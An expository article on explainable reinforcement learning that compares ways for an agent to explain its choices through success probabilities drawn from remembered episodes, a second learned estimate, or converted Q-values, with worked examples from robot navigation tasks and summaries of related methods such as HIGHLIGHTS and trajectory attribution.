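# How reinforcement-learning agents can explain their choices to users: memory, added learning and introspection compared

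## What a user asks and why the agent's own numbers do not answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. It tries actions, receives a number scoring the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. The method has produced strong players of board games and video games, and robots that find their own way to a goal. It has also produced programs whose choices are hard to explain, because all they contain after training is a large set of numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to derive reasons for a program's choices from those numbers.

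Even an agent's developers may not know why it made a choice. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recall the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move changed the course of the game, and David Silver of DeepMind reportedly had no idea why the program had made it until he went through the calculations. Someone who shares a house with a robot can't do that, so she can only ask the robot.

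*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot should answer with a chance of success, such as "going left has a 74% chance of reaching the table."

### From rewards to Q-values

Researchers call the learner the *agent*. At each step it observes its situation (the *state*), takes an *action*, and receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

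In the main test task of the 2020 paper, a simulated robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. The left door of room 0 leads to room 1 and the right door to room 2. These rooms begin two symmetric paths to the table, each passing through two of the four rooms in the middle. Each of those four rooms also has an exit that leaves the level. A robot that takes an exit cannot come back, so the attempt fails and the next one begins in room 0. In each room the robot has three actions: go through the left door, go through the right door (left and right from its own point of view) or stay. Reaching the table brings a reward of +1 and leaving by an exit brings −1. In one version every action leads where it should. In another the *slip rate* σ is 0.1, so one time in ten the intended move is not guaranteed, and a robot that heads for room 1 may end up in room 2 or stay in room 0.

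The robot receives no reward for its first move, even when that move is right. Reinforcement learning accounts for the delay with a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Cruz and colleagues set γ to 0.9. If the robot starts in room 0 and makes no mistakes, it receives the reward of 1 on its third move, two steps later than a reward for the first move, so the reward counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The *Q-value*, written Q(s,a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. Six rooms with three actions each make a table of 18 Q-values.

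Those entries are useless at first, and the agent corrects them through experience. In the six rooms it uses a rule called SARSA, named after the five things used in each correction: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket subtracts the old Q-value from an estimate of the same quantity that is informed by one more step. This newer estimate adds the reward r just received to the discounted Q-value of the next state s′ and next action a′. The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how much of the difference the agent adds to the old Q-value. Suppose that Q(room 0, left) is 0.50. The robot goes left, gets no reward, and in room 1 picks an action with a Q-value of 0.80. The newer estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, the difference is 0.22, and Q(room 0, left) rises by 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066 to 0.566. Over 300 episodes, these updates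 spread the influence of the +1 reward back from the table, room by room, to the start.

SARSA updates each Q-value using the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning, a common alternative, uses the highest Q-value in the next state. A SARSA value therefore reflects how the agent behaves, including its mistakes.

The agent will sometimes blunder, because it has to try actions other than the one with the highest Q-value to find out whether it has underrated them. *Softmax* selection gives every action a chance proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favors higher values. Cruz and colleagues set τ to 0.25. With Q-values of 0.60 for right, 0.566 for left and 0.40 for staying, the robot would go right 43% of the time, left 38% and stay 19%.

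A table needs an entry for every state and action. In a second task from the same paper, a robot arm sorts six objects, and its state is a camera image of 64 × 64 pixels. There are too many possible images to list in a table, so a neural network takes the image as input and outputs a Q-value for each of four actions. These values mean the same as before, but it is even harder to trace where they came from.

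### Why −0.181 is no answer

Now a user asks the robot why it went left. The reply that the agent's own numbers allow, in the example that Cruz and colleagues give, is that the Q-value of going left in the current state is −0.181. They set beside it the reply they would prefer, that going left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. Both figures come from an earlier experiment in a grid of three by four cells, where the action was in fact "down". Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, a set of lecture slides, gives the values for all four actions open to the agent in that cell:

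| Action | Q-value | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

The best Q-value here is −0.181, but a layperson would be unlikely to guess that, since a minus sign suggests a bad move. She also couldn't convert Q-values into success probabilities in her head, because a given difference in Q-value doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in success probability. Between down and right, the Q-values differ by 0.230 and the success probabilities by 8 points; between right and up, they differ by 0.587 and nearly 66 points. The softmax percentages look more usable but are no better, because they measure how often the agent picks an action rather than how often the action works. At a temperature of 0.25, this agent would go right only 27% of the time, although going right succeeds in about two cases out of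 three.

A Q-value is an amount of reward, and Cruz and colleagues observe that it need not mean anything in terms of the problem the user cares about. For example, the flawless robot three moves from the table takes the same route and never fails under each of the following settings, but its Q-value changes. With a reward of 1 for reaching the table, the Q-value is 0.25 when γ is 0.5, 0.81 when γ is 0.9, and about 0.98 when γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 100, the Q-value is 81. If the designer keeps γ at 0.9 but makes the agent hurry by giving no reward for arrival and a penalty of 1 for every move (and a much larger one for an exit), the Q-value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71.

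For the same reason, a Q-value has no natural zero or maximum. The maximum in the six rooms is 1 because the designers chose it. In the sorting task a perfect run earns 3, since each of the first five objects brings 0.4 and the last brings 1. A higher Q-value in one task can therefore go with a lower chance of success than a smaller Q-value in another. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed both kinds of sentence to members of the public in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*. Their examples pair a Q-value of 0.465 with a 60.8% chance of success for the robot arm, but a Q-value of −0.411 with a 65.6% chance in the grid. The paper also prints the Q-value of the winning move in the grid as 0.181, without its minus sign. That looks like a misprint, but a reader who saw only that sentence could not tell.

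An engineer might also reply that the action maximises future collected reward, or that it is the next one under the optimal policy. Cruz and colleagues reject both replies as unacceptable for people without technical training. Both may be true, but an engineer could give either for every action of a well-trained agent, in any state, so a user learns nothing from them about this particular action.

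### Why, why not, and two sorts of reason

People might ask a robot many questions, such as what it is doing, how to do something, or what would happen if something were different. Cruz and colleagues consider "why?" and "why not?" the most important questions for non-experts, as in "Why did you step forward just now?" and "Why did you not turn right?" The second question calls for a *contrastive* explanation, which compares the action taken with the one the user had in mind. Several papers call such an explanation counterfactual, which can mislead because other researchers use that word for a changed version of the state in which the agent would have acted differently.

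An agent can answer either question with two kinds of explanation. A *state-based* explanation points to features of the situation, as in "I chose this action because of that feature." When the state is an image, the explanation is often a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to mark the pixels that most influenced the choice. A *goal-driven* explanation justifies an action by its effect on reaching the goal, as in "This action gives an 85% chance of success, and that one gives 38%." Dazeley and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "zero-order" explanations, which cover a system's immediate reaction to its input, and "first-order" explanations, which bring in its current goal.

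They also argue that the goal matters more in reinforcement learning than in most of machine learning. A program that labels photographs treats each one separately, so a user can sensibly ask only which part of the picture, or which stage of the processing, produced a label. A reinforcement-learning agent's current state depends on its previous action, and the reward that shaped its current choice may be many steps ahead. A heat map over the left-hand door shows the user what the robot responded to, but not what the robot is trying to achieve by going through it.

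### What a success probability gives, and what it leaves out

The *success probability* of an action is the chance that the agent completes its task if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. It lies between 0 and 1 whatever rewards the designer sets, and 100% means the same in the six rooms as at the sorting table. The same figures can be used to answer both questions. In the grid, the robot went down because that has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, and it did not go left because left has no chance, compared with 73.6% for down. For now, people write these sentences from the figures. The 2020 paper leaves automatic wording for later work.

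Someone still has to define success, and Cruz and colleagues use criteria that suit each scenario. For the robot arm, success means all six objects are in the right place. An arm that sorts five and then drops the sixth on the wrong table has failed, although it collected a reward for each of the five. The chance of success also depends as much on the agent as on the world. A beginner and a trained robot at the same door have different chances because the outcome depends heavily on what each does after going through.

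The success probability also leaves out time, which the Q-value reflects. If the flawless robot wastes one turn in room 0 before it sets off, its Q-value for that turn is 0.73 instead of 0.81, but its chance of reaching the table is still 100%. Something like this happened in the six rooms, where the success probabilities of going left, going right and staying put had all converged to similar values after 300 episodes. Left and right should have similar values because the paths are symmetric, but three nearly equal figures do little to explain to a user why the robot did not stay where it was.

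Another gap probably matters most to a user. A success probability measures how good an action is for reaching the goal, but not what in the situation makes it good. Nobody could tell from 73.6% against 65.6% whether something blocks the way on the right or the agent has merely practised that route less. Someone who wants to correct the robot, or move the furniture for it, needs to know which. Cruz concedes at the end of his slides that goal-driven and feature-based explanations need to be combined.

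### Where the figure can come from

An agent stores Q-values but not probabilities of success, which it must get from recorded experience, added learning or the Q-values themselves. *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2019) uses a *memory-based* method, which counts remembered outcomes. The same three researchers and Ithan Moreira added two more methods in the 2020 paper, published in Neural Computing and Applications in 2021. The *learning-based* method trains a second estimate alongside the Q-value, and the *introspection-based* method converts the Q-value itself.

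Much of the motive was to reduce storage. A record of experience grows with every episode, and *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) says this growth hinders the 2019 method in tasks with continuous states. The 2020 paper presents the choice among the methods as a trade-off between accuracy and either memory use or the range of problems a method can handle.

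This work is a small part of the field. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and by how they explain it. The two main approaches for single actions are feature importance, which includes saliency maps (54 works), and expected outcomes, which explains an action by its probable results (31 works). The 2019 and 2020 papers are in the second group, under the subheading "Probability", which has only four works. The other two, from 2009 and 2011, predate the work with Cruz's robots by about a decade. Both compute the chance of reaching certain types of state and put it into template sentences, and the 2011 system advised students on their choice of courses.

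Saulières also found that 55 of the 238 papers directly within the field check their explanations against those of another method. The 2020 paper compares its three methods with one another, using the figures counted from memory as the baseline.

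## Counting remembered successes and showing past episodes

An agent can find out how often an action leads to success by keeping score. The 2019 method does this during training, and Cruz and colleagues print it in their 2020 paper as a few extra lines inside the SARSA procedure. Beside its Q-values the agent keeps two tables of counts, each with one entry for every pair of state and action. T_t(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. T_s(s,a) is the number of those times that fell within a successful episode. Each episode runs like this:

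1. The agent starts with an empty list.
2. It takes an action, writes the state and the action on the list, and adds 1 to that pair's entry in T_t.
3. It observes the reward and the next state, chooses its next action by softmax and corrects the pair's Q-value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the goal or an "aversive" state, such as an exit in the six rooms.
5. If it reached the goal, it goes back through the list and adds 1 to T_s for every entry. After a failure it leaves T_s as it was.
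6. It divides the counts to get each pair's success probability, P_s(s,a) = T_s(s,a) / T_t(s,a).

The counts don't affect which actions the agent chooses, so it learns exactly what it would have learned without them. Step 5 gives every action on the list the same credit, however long before the goal it came, so the figure doesn't use a discount factor. The list starts empty in each episode, so the agent only needs to keep the two tables between episodes. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless calculate the method's memory use as if it kept every episode.

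Suppose rooms 1 and 3 form the left-hand path through the six rooms, and the robot has completed three episodes. In episode 1, it goes left from room 0 to room 1 and fails by leaving through the exit there. In episode 2, it goes from room 0 through rooms 1 and 3 to the table. In episode 3, it stays in room 0 for two turns, then takes the same path as in episode 2.

| State and action | T_t | T_s | P_s |
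|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0, left | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Room 0, stay | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Room 0, right | 0 | 0 | none |
| Room 1, exit | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Room 1, on to room 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Room 3, on to the table | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Some of these figures make sense, since going on from room 1 works and leaving by the exit does not. But if a user asks why the robot went left instead of staying put, the figures make staying look like the better choice, by 100% to 67%. For the right-hand door the division is 0/0, and the published procedure has no rule for that case. The sensible answer is that the robot has never tried that door.

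### The grid-world tests

Cruz and colleagues (2019) tested the method in two versions of a small grid, one unbounded with aversive regions and one bounded. The success probabilities for the three-by-four grid in Cruz's slides come from counts of this kind. The probabilities for moving up and left are zero, with Q-values close to −1, which would fit an aversive region one step away in both directions. An agent that steps into such a region never reaches the goal, so the success count T_s stays at zero however often the agent takes that step.

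The 2019 agent could also give the number of transitions needed to reach the goal, which tells the user how long success takes as well as how likely it is. An agent could get this number from the same list by counting the entries from an action to the end of a successful episode. In the example above, going left from room 0 led to the table in three moves, and the first decision to stay led there in five. In a bounded grid, the number of transitions may be the only useful figure. If the agent can't leave the grid and nothing else ends an episode early, every episode eventually finishes at the goal, and every action the agent has tried scores 100%. The 2020 version of the procedure no longer computes the number of transitions.

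Cruz and colleagues concluded from the tests that the agent could explain its behaviour at any moment, in a way that non-experts would understand. The figures are always available because the agent recomputes them after every episode. At this stage, the researchers relied on their own judgement that non-experts would understand them. In their 2022 paper, they acknowledge that earlier work had not measured how much the probabilities help end-users.

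Cruz's slides also include a later application, a spaceship problem with several sub-tasks. The agent computes success probabilities for the sub-tasks and for the whole problem, so it could tell a user which sub-task is likely to fail.

### Where the count misleads

The agent improves as it gains experience, but its early failures stay in the count. Suppose that a robot has gone left from room 0 in 100 episodes. It reached the table in 20 of the first 50, when it was still choosing exits poorly, and in 48 of the last 50. The count gives a success rate of 68%, although the robot now succeeds 96% of the time. A user who hears 68% may well stop relying on a robot that fails only once in 25 attempts. If the robot keeps succeeding 96% of the time, the figure will be 82% after 200 total attempts and will reach 95% only after 2,800.

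This is a bigger problem for a "why not?" answer, because some figures are more out of date than others. Suppose the same robot tried the right-hand door 40 times, nearly always in its early days, reached the table 16 times, and then settled on the left. Its record now shows 68% for left and 40% for right. The two paths are equally hard, so the 28-point gap comes from how little the robot had practised when it tried the right-hand door. It also learned from those attempts, so the 40% may not describe how well it would do through that door now. Cruz and colleagues plotted an average over 20 agents for the six rooms, which could hide gaps of this kind, because some agents may settle on the left and others on the right.

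Remembered success rates are unreliable for rarely tried actions, even when the agent's skill is constant. One success in one attempt gives 100%, just as 50 in 50 does. With softmax selection, the agent seldom tries the actions it rates lowest, and these are often the ones a user means when asking "why not?"

The method also counts each visit within an episode as separate evidence. Suppose the robot stays in room 0 once in each of two successful episodes and eight times in one failed episode. Then T_t is 10, T_s is 2 and the success probability of staying is 20%, although the robot succeeded in two of the three episodes. This mostly averages out with a fixed policy and many episodes, but it may not if episodes have a time limit, because a robot that repeats a choice until time runs out adds many failures to the same entry.

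### Remedies

Ordinary statistical methods can fix each of these faults. To correct for repeated visits, the agent can count a pair at most once per episode, which changes the 20% in the last example to two out of three.

To limit the effect of old failures, the robot can count only recent results. Its last 50 attempts at going left give a success rate of 96%. It has to store these results in order so that it can drop the oldest when it adds a new one. A window of the last 50 attempts at each action doesn't help with an action the robot has abandoned, since all 50 may be old. A window of the last 50 episodes would contain no results for that action, so the robot would have to report that it has no recent experience of it.

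Decaying counts have a similar effect and don't need an ordered record. Before adding a new result for a pair, the agent multiplies both of the pair's counts by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. A result from k attempts ago has a weight of 0.95^k. The weights add up to about 20, so the success rate mostly reflects roughly the last 20 attempts. If the robot's successes were spread evenly within each half of its 100 episodes, this method would give a success rate of 92%. A factor of 0.9 would give 96%, but the total weight would be only 10, and a single unlucky failure would lower the rate by about ten points.

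For small counts, the agent can add an interval to the figure, giving the range of true rates compatible with the results so far. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice, is 21% to 94% for two successes in three attempts and 87% to 99% for 48 in 50. In the three-episode example, the intervals for going left and for staying overlap almost entirely, so the robot would have no grounds for ranking the two actions. For the pooled 68 in 100, however, the interval is 58% to 76%, which excludes the true current rate of 96%. The interval accounts for chance but not for changes in the robot, so it is only safe on recent data. For a layperson, "it worked two of the three times I tried it" is probably clearer than any interval.

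Another option is to start recording only after training is over. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) leaves this choice to the user. Data from training preserve the difficulties the agent met while learning, while data from afterwards better represent its final policy. Recording after training keeps early mistakes out of the success probabilities, but a trained agent hardly ever takes the actions that a "why not?" question is about. Someone would have to force the agent to take the rejected action, ideally in a simulator, and then let it continue from there.

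### Clips of important moments

Even an accurate count records only whether each episode succeeded or failed. An agent that stores the episodes can show a user what happened in them, but hundreds of episodes are too many for a user to watch. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects a few short clips as a summary. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines such a summary as a set of k *trajectories*, each a sequence of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them.

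The raw material is a set of simulated runs, along with the agent's Q-values for the states it passes through. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the rule for choosing among these states:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The importance I(s) of a state is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, so a state is important if a wrong action there would lose a lot of future reward. At each step of a run, the program replaces the least important state in the summary with the current state if the current state is more important. It also saves the neighbouring states, so the user gets a short video of how the agent reached that state and what it did next.

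This rule can fill a summary with near-copies of one scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces it only if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay in the summary if nothing more important resembles it.

In the six-room example, for the flawless robot with γ at 0.9, the last room has an importance of 2, because the door to the table is worth 1 and the exit is worth −1. Room 0 has an importance of only 0.08, because left and right are both worth 0.81 and staying is worth 0.73. A user would therefore see clips of the robot walking past exits, but probably none of it choosing between left and right, which is the choice she asked about.

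*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version of the formula that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. In the cell of the grid world where down scores −0.181, right −0.411 and the other two actions −0.998, this reduces the importance from 0.817 to 0.230, because going right is a reasonable alternative to going down. The paper's own method, designed for comparing agents, selects clips around states where two agents disagree. Someone choosing between two household robots could learn more from these clips than from two separate sets of highlights.

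A large gap between Q-values still shows little about what the agent is working towards. When *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the original formula to Pacman, the important states were those where Pacman was right beside food or, in the hunting scenarios, fairly close to a ghost. A wrong move matters a lot in these states, but they aren't necessarily good examples of the intermediate positions an agent should aim for. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) objects instead that choosing separate states ignores the sequence connecting them. Its method uses the agent's value function to score whole trajectories and contrasts them with alternatives.

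### Interestingness elements

Sequeira and Gervasio build on HIGHLIGHTS but argue that importance is only one reason to show a moment. Their agent stores three sets of counts: how often it visited each state, how often it took each action there, and how often each next state followed. Dividing the last count by the one before it gives an estimate of the chance that an action leads to a particular state. The agent also keeps its Q-values and the value V(s) of each state, which is the highest Q-value there. From these data it extracts what Sequeira and Gervasio call *interestingness elements*, of which their user study covered four groups:

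| Element | How the program selects it | What a clip can show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | The most and least visited states | Typical behaviour; places the agent has explored too little or learned to avoid |
| Certain and uncertain executions | States where the agent's choices were most concentrated or most spread out | Parts of the task it has learned well; points where it may need help |
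| Maxima and minima | States whose value is at least as high, or as low, as that of every state observed to follow | Situations the agent favors; situations it would rather escape |
| Sequences to a maximum | The likeliest path from a minimum to a maximum, with preference for a high value at the end | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

To measure certainty, the program takes the proportion p of visits on which the agent chose each of the N actions in a state, and computes how even the proportions are:

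evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

The result is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it chose all the actions equally often. The beginner robot in room 0, which goes right 43% of the time, goes left 38% and stays 19%, scores 0.95. A high score does not always mean that the robot needs help, though. A robot that takes each of the two symmetric doors half the time scores 0.63, even though both doors are correct choices.

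Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately take these proportions from the recorded history, because it includes situations that were hard to learn and that the final policy might not show. Early experience distorts a success probability, but it is useful here because the user wants to know where the agent had trouble.

For each element, the program cuts clips with an equal number of steps before and after the chosen moment. Once it has as many clips as the summary allows, it considers each new candidate and keeps the set whose clips differ most from one another. It measures this by multiplying the largest distance between any two clips by the smallest. The distance might be how different two scenes look or how far apart in time they occurred. The user sees the clips joined into one video. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that viewers sometimes could not tell which moment a clip was meant to show, so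 they made the picture fade in and out around each highlight.

They tested the system on Frogger, a video game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river on floating logs. One of their agents received a penalty of 10,000 for each death in the river, compared with 200 for the others. In 2,000 test games it never jumped into the water, but it also never got past the first level. Cars hit 3,604 of its frogs, and the other 2,396 ran out of moves. A clip of this agent avoiding the river would make it look competent. In the user study, summaries that showed only good moments or only bad ones could give people false expectations of an agent.

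Sequeira and Gervasio call their analysis introspection, which can mislead because it relies on a history of interaction that the agent has to record. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019), a preliminary version, used the same word for an examination of the task, then of the agent's behaviour, then of the two combined. Some of the elements also use the agent's values, but the system as a whole is memory-based. It has little in common with the introspection-based method of Cruz and colleagues, which converts a Q-value without any record.

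### Retrieving a similar situation

The clips discussed so far show how an agent behaves in general. A user who asks about one particular decision may learn more from a similar past case. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Dataset Similarity Explanation. It finds an observation from the agent's training that is similar to the current one and plays a video of what the agent did from that point on. For example, given an image of Ms. Pacman in a corner of the maze, it would find a training image with a similar layout and show the user the moves that followed.

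A video of a past episode gives the user a concrete picture of where an action may lead, which a percentage alone does not. In that test, people who saw such videos identified the agent's goal about half the time, compared with a quarter by guessing. But each video shows only one episode, so the user's impression depends on which one the program happens to find. If an action succeeds 68% of the time, nearly a third of the stored examples end in failure. The example may also come from early in training and show a blunder that the agent no longer makes. Two scenes can also look alike but differ in the detail that decides the outcome, such as the direction in which a ghost is moving. Restricting the search to recent episodes and showing several cases along with the success rate among them would reduce some of these problems.

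### Tracing a decision to the experience behind it

A similar past case shows what happened before, but it may not be why the agent acts as it does now. One can look for that reason by finding which training data would, if removed, change the agent's action. Researchers had already traced the outputs of other machine-learning models to individual training examples. As *TREX* (2026) notes, a reinforcement-learning agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, so researchers in this field usually trace decisions to trajectories.

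Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, apply the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the decision. That would require retraining the agent on subset after subset, and even the 60 trajectories in their grid world have more than a billion billion subsets. They therefore sort the trajectories into groups and remove one group at a time.

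A neural network first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that similar trajectories are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the embeddings into groups and determines the number of groups automatically. It found ten groups in the grid world and eight in Seaquest, a submarine video game. For Seaquest, the researchers had cut 717 recorded trajectories into 30-step pieces. Many groups corresponded to recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava or filling up with oxygen. For each group, Deshmukh and colleagues train a new agent in the same way on all the data except that group.

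When a user asks about a decision, the program checks what each of these new agents would do in the same state and picks out those whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several qualify, it chooses the one whose training data differ least from the full set, judged by a combined embedding of all the trajectories in the data. The group of trajectories left out of that agent's training is the explanation, and the user sees the three from the group that best match the situation. The method is memory-based because it shows past trajectories, but it also requires a good deal of extra training, with ten more agents for the grid world alone.

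If the agent learned the same thing from two groups, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and neither appears to matter. In a task with discrete actions, every new agent may make the same choice as the original. All the differences are then zero and every group ties for the largest, but the published procedure still selects one of them as the cause. A safer version would report that no single group accounts for the decision.

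The evidence for the method is mixed. In a small test on a grid navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues found that participants misidentified the influences on a decision 30% of the time on average, and took this as a sign that such tools are needed. In a reproducibility study of *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) partly confirmed three of the original claims, including that agents trained on fewer trajectories estimate a lower future reward from the starting state. They could not support the claim about human participants.

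Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory may contain several kinds of behaviour, so pointing to all of it explains little. If a submarine surfaces for air, shoots at a shark and rescues a diver in one trajectory, a user who asks why it surfaced needs only the part about air. Their method divides trajectories into segments of coherent behaviour that recur across the data, and attributes each action to a group of segments. Rishav and colleagues report that the method beat trajectory-level methods in four offline environments on fidelity to the agent, coherence of the groups and human preference.

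## Learning a second estimate of success

An agent can also learn success probabilities the way it learns Q-values, by correcting an estimate after every action. In the learning-based method, Cruz and colleagues give the agent a second table with one entry for each state-action pair. They call each entry a *P-value*, written P(s,a), which is unrelated to the p-value in statistics. The table has a fixed size, and the agent doesn't need a record of past episodes.

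After each action the agent corrects its Q-value by SARSA as before, then corrects the P-value of the same state and action:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) + α [ φ + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a) ]

The success flag φ is 1 if the action completed the task and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α, the next state s′ and the next action a′ are the same as in the Q-value's correction. The flag replaces the reward, and there is no discount factor, so a success counts in full however many steps away it is.

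Suppose α is 0.3 and P(room 0, left) is 0.50. The robot goes left, and the action it picks next in room 1 has a P-value of 0.90. The task isn't finished, so φ is 0 and the bracket is 0 + 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. P(room 0, left) rises by 0.12 to 0.62. On its third move, the robot takes the door to the table, which also has a P-value of 0.90. Now φ is 1 and there is no next action, so the bracket is 1 + 0 − 0.90 = 0.10 and the P-value rises to 0.93. If the robot had slipped and left by the exit, the bracket would have been −0.90 and the P-value would have dropped to 0.63.

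An agent that counts successes must wait until the episode ends to credit its first move. The agent here instead immediately revises its estimate for going left, using what it already knows about room 1. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*.

### Why the result is a probability

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so φ can be 1 only once. The sum of φ over an episode is therefore 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and its average over many episodes is the share that succeed. A P-value estimates this average, which is the success probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies the same reasoning to unsafe states. If an episode stops at the first unsafe state, the expected number of unsafe states is the probability of ever reaching one.

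For a fixed policy, the correct P-value of an action equals the average of φ + P(s′,a′) over everything that might happen next. Suppose going left leads to room 1 nine times in ten and to room 2 otherwise, and the robot's chances of success from those rooms are 95% and 85%. Its chance of success if it goes left is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 94%. The agent doesn't know these frequencies, so each update moves the P-value part of the way towards a single sample of φ + P(s′,a′). This is *policy evaluation*, the standard procedure for finding the values of a given policy, with success as the only reward.

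*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) generalised the idea to any prediction of this form. Each of its *general value functions* predicts a quantity that a designer specifies by four choices: which policy the agent follows, when to stop, what number to collect at each step, and what number to collect at the end. For a P-value, the agent follows its own policy until the episode ends, collects nothing on the way, and collects 1 if it ends at the goal or 0 if it ends anywhere else. If the agent instead collected 1 per step and nothing at the end, the function would predict how many more moves the episode will last. An agent could learn this prediction in a third table, which would supply the information about time that a success probability leaves out.

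Sutton and colleagues also point out that a discount factor can represent a constant chance of stopping early with no reward. The flawless robot's Q-value of 0.81 is therefore also a success probability, but for a robot with a 10% chance of breaking down after each of its first two moves. The P-value leaves out these imaginary breakdowns.

All this depends on the episodes ending. If the policy keeps the robot in room 0 forever, the next state and action are the same as the current ones, so the two P-values in the bracket cancel and the entry keeps its initial value. An initial value of 0 happens to be right, but 0.5 would stay wrong. A discount factor would have pulled it down to 0.

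The states that end an episode also need a value of 0. If a designer started every entry at 0.5, including those for the room with the table, the target for the last successful step would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) avoids this by setting the discount to 0 for the transition that ends an episode, which removes the next value from the sum. The discount should also be 0 when a time limit ends an attempt. The state should then include the time left, because a robot in room 1 has a much better chance with fifty moves left than with one.

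Finally, a P-value describes the policy the agent follows while it learns, including its exploratory actions. If a robot explores during training but always takes its best action afterwards, its P-values will still reflect mistakes it no longer makes when it starts work. It would have to keep updating them for a while after it stops exploring.

### What the separate flag allows

Designers often add small rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called *reward shaping*. The sorting arm's reward for each object is one example, and the arm also loses 0.01 for each step after the 18th. Its success flag could exclude these adjustments and be 1 when the whole task is done. Cruz and colleagues see this as the main benefit of keeping the two values separate, since designers can change the reward to suit learning without changing what the flag means. Changing the reward may still change how the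 arm behaves, and therefore its chance of success, but an estimate of 60% would still mean a 60% chance of completing the task.

A drawback of this separation is that the agent doesn't use its P-values to choose actions. Suppose one route takes two moves and succeeds 85% of the time, and another takes five moves and succeeds 95% of the time. With a reward of 1 at the goal, no penalty for failure and γ at 0.9, the Q-values are 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77 and 0.9⁴ × 0.95 = 0.62. The agent prefers the short route because it is quicker, even though that route has the lower P-value. "I took this route because it has an 85% chance of success" would therefore be a poor answer to a user who knows about the other route. Even when both tables favour the same action, the P-value predicts how likely the action is to succeed but doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

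### Where the estimate goes wrong

P-values start at zero and take time to rise. If the robot takes the same three-move path to the table in its first three episodes, counting gives 100% for the first move, while its P-value is 2.7% with α at 0.3. In the first episode only the last move's P-value rises, because each earlier move is updated from the P-value of the next move, which is still zero. Each further episode extends the rise back by one move. The first move reaches 62% after ten flawless episodes and passes 90% after sixteen. An *eligibility trace*, which Sutton and colleagues use in their system, speeds this up by applying each correction to several earlier steps at once.

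The zeros also make an untried action look certain to fail. The P-table gives 0% where a count of successes over attempts would give 0/0. The agent would need to store the number of attempts beside each P-value to tell the user whether a zero means that the action has always failed or has never been tried.

Lag in the learned estimate may explain part of the published result. After 300 episodes without slips, Cruz and colleagues' P-values for all three first moves were close to 90%, but the agents were probably succeeding more often than that by then. For example, if the right door has a Q-value of 0.8 and an exit has −0.5, softmax at their temperature picks the exit only about once in 200 choices.

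As the agent keeps taking an action, early failures have less and less effect on the action's P-value, unlike with counts. For the last move before the table, the seven most recent attempts carry about 92% of the weight when α is 0.3. In the version of the task with slips, the learned figures ended slightly higher than the counted ones. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the lack of discounting, but counting doesn't discount either, so the reduced weight of early failures seems a likelier reason. When the agent stops taking an action, the action's P-value stops changing, as does its count.

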